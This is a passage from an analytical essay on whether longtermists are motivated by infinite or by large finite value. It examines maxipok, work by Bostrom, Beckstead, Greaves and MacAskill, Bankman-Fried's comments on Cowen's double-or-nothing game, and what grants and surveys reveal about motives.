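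Bostrom adds that there must be no chance of getting the infinite good without accepting the wager, and no chance that accepting it leads to something infinitely bad. These conditions rarely hold for real decisions. A donor who turns down universe research may think that AI safety is a better route to infinite value, or worry that the new universes would be full of suffering. We learn much more about her motive from her refusal if she knows that the alternative has no effect on infinite value.

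Even then, the refusal is evidence about what she wants, but she may still hold an ethical theory that requires the opposite choice. A person could sincerely believe that some worlds are infinitely valuable without being motivated by that belief.

### Maxipok and maximising a probability

Someone who tries to maximise a probability may not have the infinite motive, even though Shah described fanatics as people who pursue the highest probability of infinite utility. Many longtermists follow a rule of this sort. Bostrom's maxipok, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", is a rule of thumb by which people who want to do good impartially try to make existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible.

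A person can follow maxipok without believing that the future has infinite value. Suppose the future is worth *V* if humanity avoids catastrophe and nothing if it doesn't, and let *P* be the probability of avoiding it. The expected value is *P* × *V*. If people can't change *V*, they maximise expected value by making *P* as large as possible, whether *V* is ten lives or 10<sup>24</sup>.

Someone with the infinite motive maximises the probability of achieving infinite value, which can conflict with making survival more likely. For example, suppose that creating new universes is the only route to infinite value, and that a treaty would permanently ban the dangerous kind of physics needed to create them. The ban would make survival slightly more likely, so a follower of maxipok would sign the treaty, but someone with the infinite motive would not.

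MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that maxipok can be bad advice even for people who think the far future matters most. In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable for the rest of its existence. Maxipok favours the government, but if a surviving civilisation would otherwise be worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

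To generalise this, MacAskill and Assadi compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which the person wastes their time or money. *P* is again the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The gain from the action is

(*P*<sub>*x*</sub> − *P*<sub>*b*</sub>)*K*<sub>*b*</sub> + *P*<sub>*x*</sub>(*K*<sub>*x*</sub> − *K*<sub>*b*</sub>).

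The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making a surviving civilisation better. Compared with having no world government, creating one gives 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the first term and 1 × (95 − 100) = −5 for the second, a net loss of 4.

Maxipok considers only the first term. This would be reasonable if the future were almost certain to be either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, whatever anyone did. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it:

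- Any decent civilisation might eventually become nearly ideal. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or take steps never to find out.
- Value might have a low ceiling, so that most surviving civilisations would come close to it. But they think that badness has no matching floor. There are about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, so a future devoted to suffering could be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as a utopia on Earth would be good. Even a minuscule chance of that future could make survival bad on average.
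- The best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they point out that different groups may divide up space. If those who would use it best controlled 30% of it, the future would have roughly 30% of its possible value.

They also argue that people should be unsure whether Dichotomy is true, and that averaging over the possibilities usually gives a good deal of probability to futures of middling value. Their case against maxipok therefore assumes that such futures are reasonably likely and that people today can affect which one humanity gets. To support the second assumption, they argue that permanent institutions enforced by AI, or a lasting division of space, are at least as likely this century as extinction.

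One commenter on the forum version, *Against Maxipok*, suggested that most ways of permanently locking in a worse future would leave less than 10% of the future's potential value, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes themselves. Another thought that if very many groups divided up space, their differences would average out, and avoiding extinction before the division would matter most. Commenters also objected that a rule of thumb can't be false, only more or less useful than other rules, and that rival governments may find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on what kind of future to build. I think these replies are a reasonable defence of maxipok as a rule of thumb, but they don't show that it should be a longtermist's only priority.

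This debate is about finite value. If a surviving humanity had any chance of infinite value and no chance of infinite harm, *K* would be infinite for every action, and the second term of the formula would contain ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Someone who follows Bostrom's extended decision rule also has a dichotomy, but theirs separates infinite good from everything else. Except when breaking ties, they group a happy civilisation that ends after a billion years with extinction.

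They might also support the world government. Its 5% loss of quality doesn't count under Bostrom's rule, so they would favour it unless it made a surviving humanity at least 1% less likely to achieve infinite good. Someone who opposes the government because of the 5% loss is therefore more likely to have the large-finite motive. (This isn't conclusive, because a person who gives infinite goods different sizes, as Ord does, could oppose it for the same reason.)

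### Mixed motives and later reasons

These tests are easier to interpret if each person has a single motive, but many people probably have several. A researcher might work on AI because she is afraid for her children and because she cares about 10<sup>24</sup> future lives. If either reason alone is enough, she will carry on when the estimated number of future lives falls, and an observer who didn't know about her children might conclude that she was pursuing infinite value. To check this, the observer would have to ask what she would do if both reasons disappeared.

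Someone may also care about infinite value only up to a point. A donor could set aside 1% of her budget for universe research and refuse to spend more, however good the opportunity. That 1% alone would suggest that she has the infinite motive, but she would fail the cost test.

People can be inconsistent too. Malde thought effective altruists are fanatical "only to a certain point". Many will choose a fund for the long-term future over the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help people now, but they probably wouldn't give money to Pascal's mugger. He said they may "put their fingers in their ears" when they hear the most extreme conclusion. A person like this might refuse to fund universe research because they have avoided thinking about it, and might choose differently if they thought it through.

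Disagreements about facts can look like differences in motive. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a newsletter summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, objected that nobody knows whether slowing AI down is safer than continuing to develop it and solving its problems before less careful developers build it. Two people who care only about the far future could therefore disagree about a pause.

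Asking people for their reasons helps, but they may have adopted those reasons after making the choice. Someone might join an AI safety group because the work is interesting and their friends are there, then read about 10<sup>24</sup> future lives and sincerely give that as their reason. Authors may also work out what a motive implies without sharing it. Bostrom's paper on timing considers only people now alive and sets infinite ethics aside, although he thinks infinite ethics is relevant and important. Better evidence would be what a person wrote while still deciding, such as a grantmaker's notes comparing two projects, especially if the notes show what would have changed the decision.

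## What do longtermists' writings, grants and surveys show?

Shah claimed in (b) that longtermists do not choose actions by how much those actions increase the probability of infinite utility. Malde was right that Bostrom sets aside the possibility of infinitely many people when he argues against wasting astronomical numbers of lives. Bostrom does this in a footnote, where he also makes a point that Malde did not mention.

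### Bostrom's footnote

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the galaxies around us, and this is his most cautious figure. But he argues that a utilitarian should care much more about whether settlement happens than about when, because galaxies last for billions of years and nobody could plausibly change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

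That exchange rate makes sense only for a finite future. Ten million years is 1% of a billion years, so the gain from lower risk and the loss from delay are about equal if the future lasts a billion years. If the future were endless and every year of it good, any finite delay would lose only a finite amount of value, and even the smallest reduction in risk would justify it.

The footnote is about discounting, which means counting a benefit for less because it comes later. Utilitarians usually reject this. Bostrom says it isn't clear that they can avoid compromising on this, because people's actions might have consequences for infinitely many others, "a possibility that we set aside for the purposes of this paper". So he brings up infinity as a difficulty for people who refuse to discount, not as a further reason to protect the future. Hanson had raised much the same difficulty with him on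 the mailing list in 1998, and in the last footnote Bostrom thanks Hanson for comments.

Bostrom also addresses people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. He considers this comparable to poverty and disease, and therefore a "very important but not completely dominating concern". He adds that some people now alive might live to enjoy a settled universe, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. A 1% chance of living a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation, if extra years keep their value.

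Someone moved by that argument cares about people now alive, as in the ordinary-stakes motive, but for the sake of an astronomical amount of value. Their priorities also differ from a longtermist's. They want advanced technology to arrive quickly as well as safely, because people now alive may otherwise die of old age before it arrives.

### Beckstead's paradox

Beckstead's (2013) doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues that what matters most is the path our descendants take over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. In outline, the argument appeals to finite value. Humanity may last that long, so the expected value of the future is astronomically great, and some actions can shape the future to a degree that isn't ridiculously small.

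Beckstead reports that the simplest plausible assumptions supporting his thesis imply fanaticism, which he defines as the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. This definition is stronger than the one Wilkinson later used. Beckstead also argues that denying fanaticism is inconsistent with other principles that seem very obvious. He has no solution, and recommends that people keep using their inconsistent principles, but "tastefully", because nobody knows of a consistent set that does better.

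So nine years before the Forum exchange, Beckstead, a leading advocate of longtermism, had drawn a conclusion close to Shah's claim (a) from his own premises, and had declined to follow it all the way. This makes Shah's next step, inferring from longtermists' failure to pursue infinite value that they reject fanaticism, less secure. Beckstead didn't embrace fanaticism, nor did he decide which of the principles behind it to give up. Someone in that position may behave just like someone who has never thought about infinity.

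He also treated his readers fairly, as claim (d) requires, by stating in the abstract that the argument had a fanatical implication.

According to the thesis's acknowledgements, MacAskill read every chapter, including one on infinite value, and Bostrom and Ord gave comments. All three had therefore already come across the problem when they later wrote about the future in finite numbers.

### Greaves and MacAskill's time horizon

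In the 2019 version of their paper on strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill assume that the future ends at some finite time *T*. They then write the difference in expected value between two actions as

*t* × Δ*S* + (*T* − *t*) × Δ*L*.

Here *t* is the length of the near future, Δ*S* is the average difference the choice makes at each moment until then, and Δ*L* is the average difference at each moment afterwards. Because *T* is so much larger than *t*, a tiny Δ*L* can outweigh a large Δ*S*. For example, a 1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years gives an expected future of 100,000 centuries. An action is then better than an alternative if it does more than one hundred-thousandth as much good in each of those centuries as the alternative does in this one.

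Greaves and MacAskill say that the exact value of *T* won't matter, which is right as long as *T* is large. They also say that they could do without an end date, which is less obvious. Without one, any fixed Δ*L* above zero makes the second term infinite, and the near future no longer affects the comparison. If the differences keep switching between good and bad, the sum may not exist.

An endless future does appear in an example about discounting. If people discounted well-being by 1% a year, an endless run of equally good years would have a finite value, and about 63% of it would come from the first century. (Greaves and MacAskill say that everything after the first century would be worth about a third as much as the first century. The correct figure is about 58%, and a third is closer to its share of the total.)

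The 2021 version leaves out the formula and doesn't discuss infinite value, although one passage comes close. Greaves and MacAskill observe that the expected number of future lives usually depends on "the 'largest' scenario in which one has any nonzero credence". Taken literally, this means that any nonzero credence in an endless future with people in it makes the expected number infinite. The largest scenario in their table is a Milky Way full of digital minds, and they don't explain why they leave out an endless one.

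Other passages are much easier to explain if their reasoning is finite. They describe a set of estimates on which their case for AI work would fail:

- The expected number of future people is only 10<sup>14</sup>.
- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%.
- Spending $1 billion would remove 0.001% of that risk.

On these figures, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, fewer than bednets would. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be unreasonable to hold all three estimates, but they accept that the argument would fail for someone who did. The argument would still hold for a person with the infinite motive, because the money would make humanity slightly more likely to survive and achieve infinite value.

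A footnote gives stronger evidence. In it, Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world were already spending 10% of its income on the most valuable longtermist projects. This doubt makes sense for people who compare finite benefits, because returns diminish. Someone pursuing infinite value wouldn't have it as long as the next project still made infinite value any more likely.

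Their reasons for choosing AI concern how good the future will be as well as whether people survive. In their scenarios, a misaligned AI or a dictator with superintelligence controls a huge population for as long as civilisation lasts. They like this example because it doesn't require anyone to believe that creating more happy people is good. A very large population will exist in any case, and the outcome affects how well those people live. Bostrom's extended decision rule gives almost no weight to such differences.

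MacAskill has continued to reason this way. In the main example in *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Assadi prefer a 1% risk of extinction to losing 5% of the value of every later century. Someone following Bostrom's rule would accept the 5% loss instead.

### Why leave infinity out?

Some statements of longtermism are compatible with a future of any length. *Against Longtermism* (2022), a critical blog post, quotes Ord's definition from *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, where he writes that "our own generation is but one page in a much longer story". People with either the infinite or the large-finite motive could agree with that.

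Less academic advocacy often gives a number. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts its argument from the possibility of 10<sup>58</sup> future people. This number is finite, though it is ten trillion times the largest figure in Greaves and MacAskill's table.

Longtermists who have thought hard about infinity have written about it openly. Beckstead mentioned it in his abstract, Bostrom wrote a paper about it, and in 2025 Ord published a system for measuring infinite futures. They did so even though a writer with the infinite motive might have tactical reasons to publish only the finite argument. Eternity is a stranger idea than a very large population, and Nanda thought that newcomers will accept only so many strange ideas at once.

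A better explanation is that infinite value makes longtermism harder to defend. Bostrom asks in *Infinite Ethics* whether problems such as infinitarian paralysis are fatal to theories that add up value, and Tarsney and Wilkinson warn that paralysis also threatens the case for longtermism. Infinite value is at least as much a problem as an attraction for these writers, and leaving it out makes the finite argument easier to state.

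Longtermists who leave infinite value out of their calculations may still give it some weight. There is direct evidence of this for Bostrom, who had published his thoughts about maximising the chance of an infinite good five years before he set the subject aside in *Astronomical Waste*. His finite calculation shows what he thought was enough to justify reducing existential risk, but not everything that made him care about it.

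### Bankman-Fried on doubling the Earth

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a well-known effective altruist until its collapse. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in January 2022 for the Conversations with Tyler podcast episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*. Cowen asked him about finite gambles and the limits of his utilitarianism.

Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. The table shows what happens to someone who keeps playing.

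| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 6 in 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 4 in 10<sup>293</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>301</sup> | 400 million |

Each round raises the expected number by 2%, so someone who maximises it never has a reason to stop. Bankman-Fried had already said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. He added caveats, for instance that a second Earth might not double the value if people would have settled it anyway, but he didn't reject the game. When Cowen suggested that he would end up with nothing, he replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

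A person who would play any number of rounds would give up one Earth for a chance, however small, of a large enough number of Earths. They therefore accept fanaticism in Wilkinson's sense, at least when the sure thing is one Earth. If claim (a) is right, they should be even keener on a chance of infinite value.

Bankman-Fried sounded uneasy about infinite value. When Cowen asked whether utilitarianism had any implications he couldn't accept, Bankman-Fried named infinity as an area where he wasn't sure what the right framework was. "All this math works really nicely as long as all the numbers are finite," he said. He added that once infinite happiness is possible, adding two things together no longer works so well. As far as he knew, nobody who had thought about the subject was happy with where they ended up.

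These were one person's spoken answers to a hypothetical question. But they bear on this report's question more directly than most published arguments, because he took an extreme position on finite value and did not extend it to infinite value, which he didn't know how to calculate with. He didn't say infinite value was impossible or unimportant.

One Effective Altruism Forum reader argued that nobody is required to play Cowen's game, because the bet makes the worst outcomes worse as well as the best ones better. The reader preferred a standard close to Tarsney's, which rules out only stochastically dominated options.

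Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, reprinted the exchange alongside remarks by Judge Kaplan, who had just sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud. Kaplan said Bankman-Fried was willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth, and knew that his trading firm was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas. That spending is poor evidence for any of the three motives.

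### What career advisers praised

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, also interviewed Bankman-Fried. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked why he had taken such a high-risk approach to doing good, and suggested the answer, "Expected value?", before Bankman-Fried could finish explaining.

*Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* reproduces that interview's introduction, which compares two choices. If you are offered either $1 million for yourself or a 10% chance of $15 million, it makes sense to take the million, because the extra money would barely make you happier. If you are choosing between $1 billion to give away and a 10% chance of $15 billion to give away, you should take the chance, because it is worth $1.5 billion on average. The introduction calls this approach "totally rational but rarely seen".

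This is advice to be risk-neutral about finite amounts of money at odds of one in ten. It concerns philanthropy in general, so it doesn't show why 80,000 Hours recommends work on AI. Someone could follow it and still refuse a one-in-a-trillion gamble, and nothing in it suggests that infinite value is the motive.

### People who accept the infinite argument

At least one longtermist openly gives infinite value a role in deciding what to support. In the long defence of fanaticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, he endorses maximising the chance of an infinitely good outcome. When a reader asked him whether fanaticism had changed his mind about what to support, he replied that it had made him "a bit more Longtermist" and mentioned the possibility that God exists and rewards people for helping each other.

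That is a modest effect for a principle that ranks any chance of infinite value above every finite good. The post also argues that everyone should be a longtermist whatever they think of fanaticism, so its author might keep supporting the same charities even if he changed his mind about infinite value.

The reader who asked the question had noticed that people drawn to fanaticism often seem to think it doesn't much change what they should support, which the reader found implausible. This is a fair reason for suspicion, because when a theory with such radical implications leads people to support what they already favoured, they may have had other reasons from the start. It isn't proof, though, since survival is useful for almost any infinite project people can now imagine.

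Other writers present the infinite argument without saying that it motivates them. Tarsney and Wilkinson work out what a theory implies. Carlsmith comes closer to stating a personal view, but he would leave infinite projects to wiser successors, so he could without contradiction work to reduce existential risk for other reasons.

### Where the money goes

In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill knew of only one major foundation, the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), that treated AI safety and policy as a key focus. It was spending less than $30 million a year on them. Any of the three motives could lead a funder to make those grants, so the total is weak evidence of which one did.

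A funder's other work can be more informative. Greaves and MacAskill mention that Open Philanthropy tried hard to find ways of helping people that do more good in the short term than bednets, but struggled. A funder that cared only about the probability of infinite value would have had little reason to look for them. But a foundation can divide its budget between people with different aims, so this is weak evidence about the motives of the staff who choose the AI grants.

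Greaves and MacAskill also name organisations that a longtermist might support. For AI, they list research groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and policy groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. The other organisations they name work on asteroids and pandemics. None of these organisations is trying to create new universes or to find physics that would permit endless computation.

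This is weak evidence against the infinite motive, because a donor who wants infinite value may think that survival comes first, and advocates can recommend only organisations that exist. In the earlier example with invented rates, a refusal to fund universe research lowered the probability of the infinite motive from 10% to about 5%. A list of recommendations that doesn't give donors the option of funding such research should lower it by less.

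Stated reasons for a grant have a different weakness, which is that they can change while the motives stay the same. In 2022, Nanda and Alexander both urged advocates to talk about the danger to people now alive instead of future generations. An organisation that took this advice could rewrite its website even if its staff still cared as much about the far future. A researcher would need to compare the projects it funded before and after to find out whether its motives had changed, especially projects such as refuges, which do little for people now alive.

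### What surveys ask

In the surveys described earlier, AI researchers estimated how likely a catastrophe is or said which dangers worried them most. Greaves and MacAskill draw on two older such surveys, one of 352 leading AI researchers about the existential risk from human-level AI, and the other of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median answer was 5% in both. That answer doesn't show whether a respondent was thinking of their children, of 10<sup>24</sup> future lives or of eternity, or whether they work on safety at all.

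Greaves and MacAskill expect a selection effect in surveys of people who work on existential risk, since those who think the danger is high are more likely to choose that work. This is a good reason to survey other researchers when estimating the risk. But the people who chose the work are the right ones to ask about their motives, and a general sample of AI researchers would contain few of them.

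The wording of a survey matters as much as its sample. Asking whether effects on the far future matter greatly can help identify longtermists, but people motivated by infinite value and people motivated by very large finite value will both say yes. A question about tiny probabilities has the same limitation, because someone could accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10<sup>24</sup> lives without caring about infinite value. A list of reasons can also mislead, because nobody can choose infinite value if it is left out, and some people may choose it when it is included even if they had never thought about it before.

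A better question would remove the infinite stakes and keep the finite ones the same. For example, researchers could ask people whether they would give less to AI safety if they learned that the future would certainly end after 10<sup>24</sup> more lives. Someone motivated by large finite value would have little reason to change their donation, while someone who gives only for the sake of infinite value would stop.

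### How well claim (b) holds up

Claim (b) is well supported as a description of the main published arguments. Bostrom set infinite consequences aside, Beckstead argued from an astronomically large future and treated the infinite implication as a paradox, and Greaves and MacAskill first assumed a finite horizon and later left infinity out. Bostrom's exchange rate and Greaves and MacAskill's doubt about spending 10% of the world's income would be hard to explain if their arguments had relied on infinite value.

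It is less certain as a claim about everyone who accepts longtermism. A handful of philosophers wrote these texts, and they may be more careful about infinity than the donors and researchers who read them. But someone who became a longtermist by reading these arguments would mostly have learned finite reasons, and people can't act for a reason that has never occurred to them. Shah's impression that most longtermists don't have infinite utility in mind is therefore plausible. The same claim about all longtermists would be too strong, since the Forum's defender of fanaticism gives infinite value at least some part in his thinking.

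(Nanda's case doesn't help to settle this. He explained his reasons unusually clearly, but he didn't really identify as a longtermist, so the claim isn't about him.)

Even if (b) is true of nearly all longtermists, Shah's conclusion (c), that they don't accept fanaticism, needs more support. Bankman-Fried was willing to risk the world on the most extreme gambles with finite payoffs, and he didn't pursue infinite value because he didn't know how to reason about it. His failure to pursue it isn't evidence that he rejected fanaticism about finite value, even if he should have pursued it, as Shah would say.
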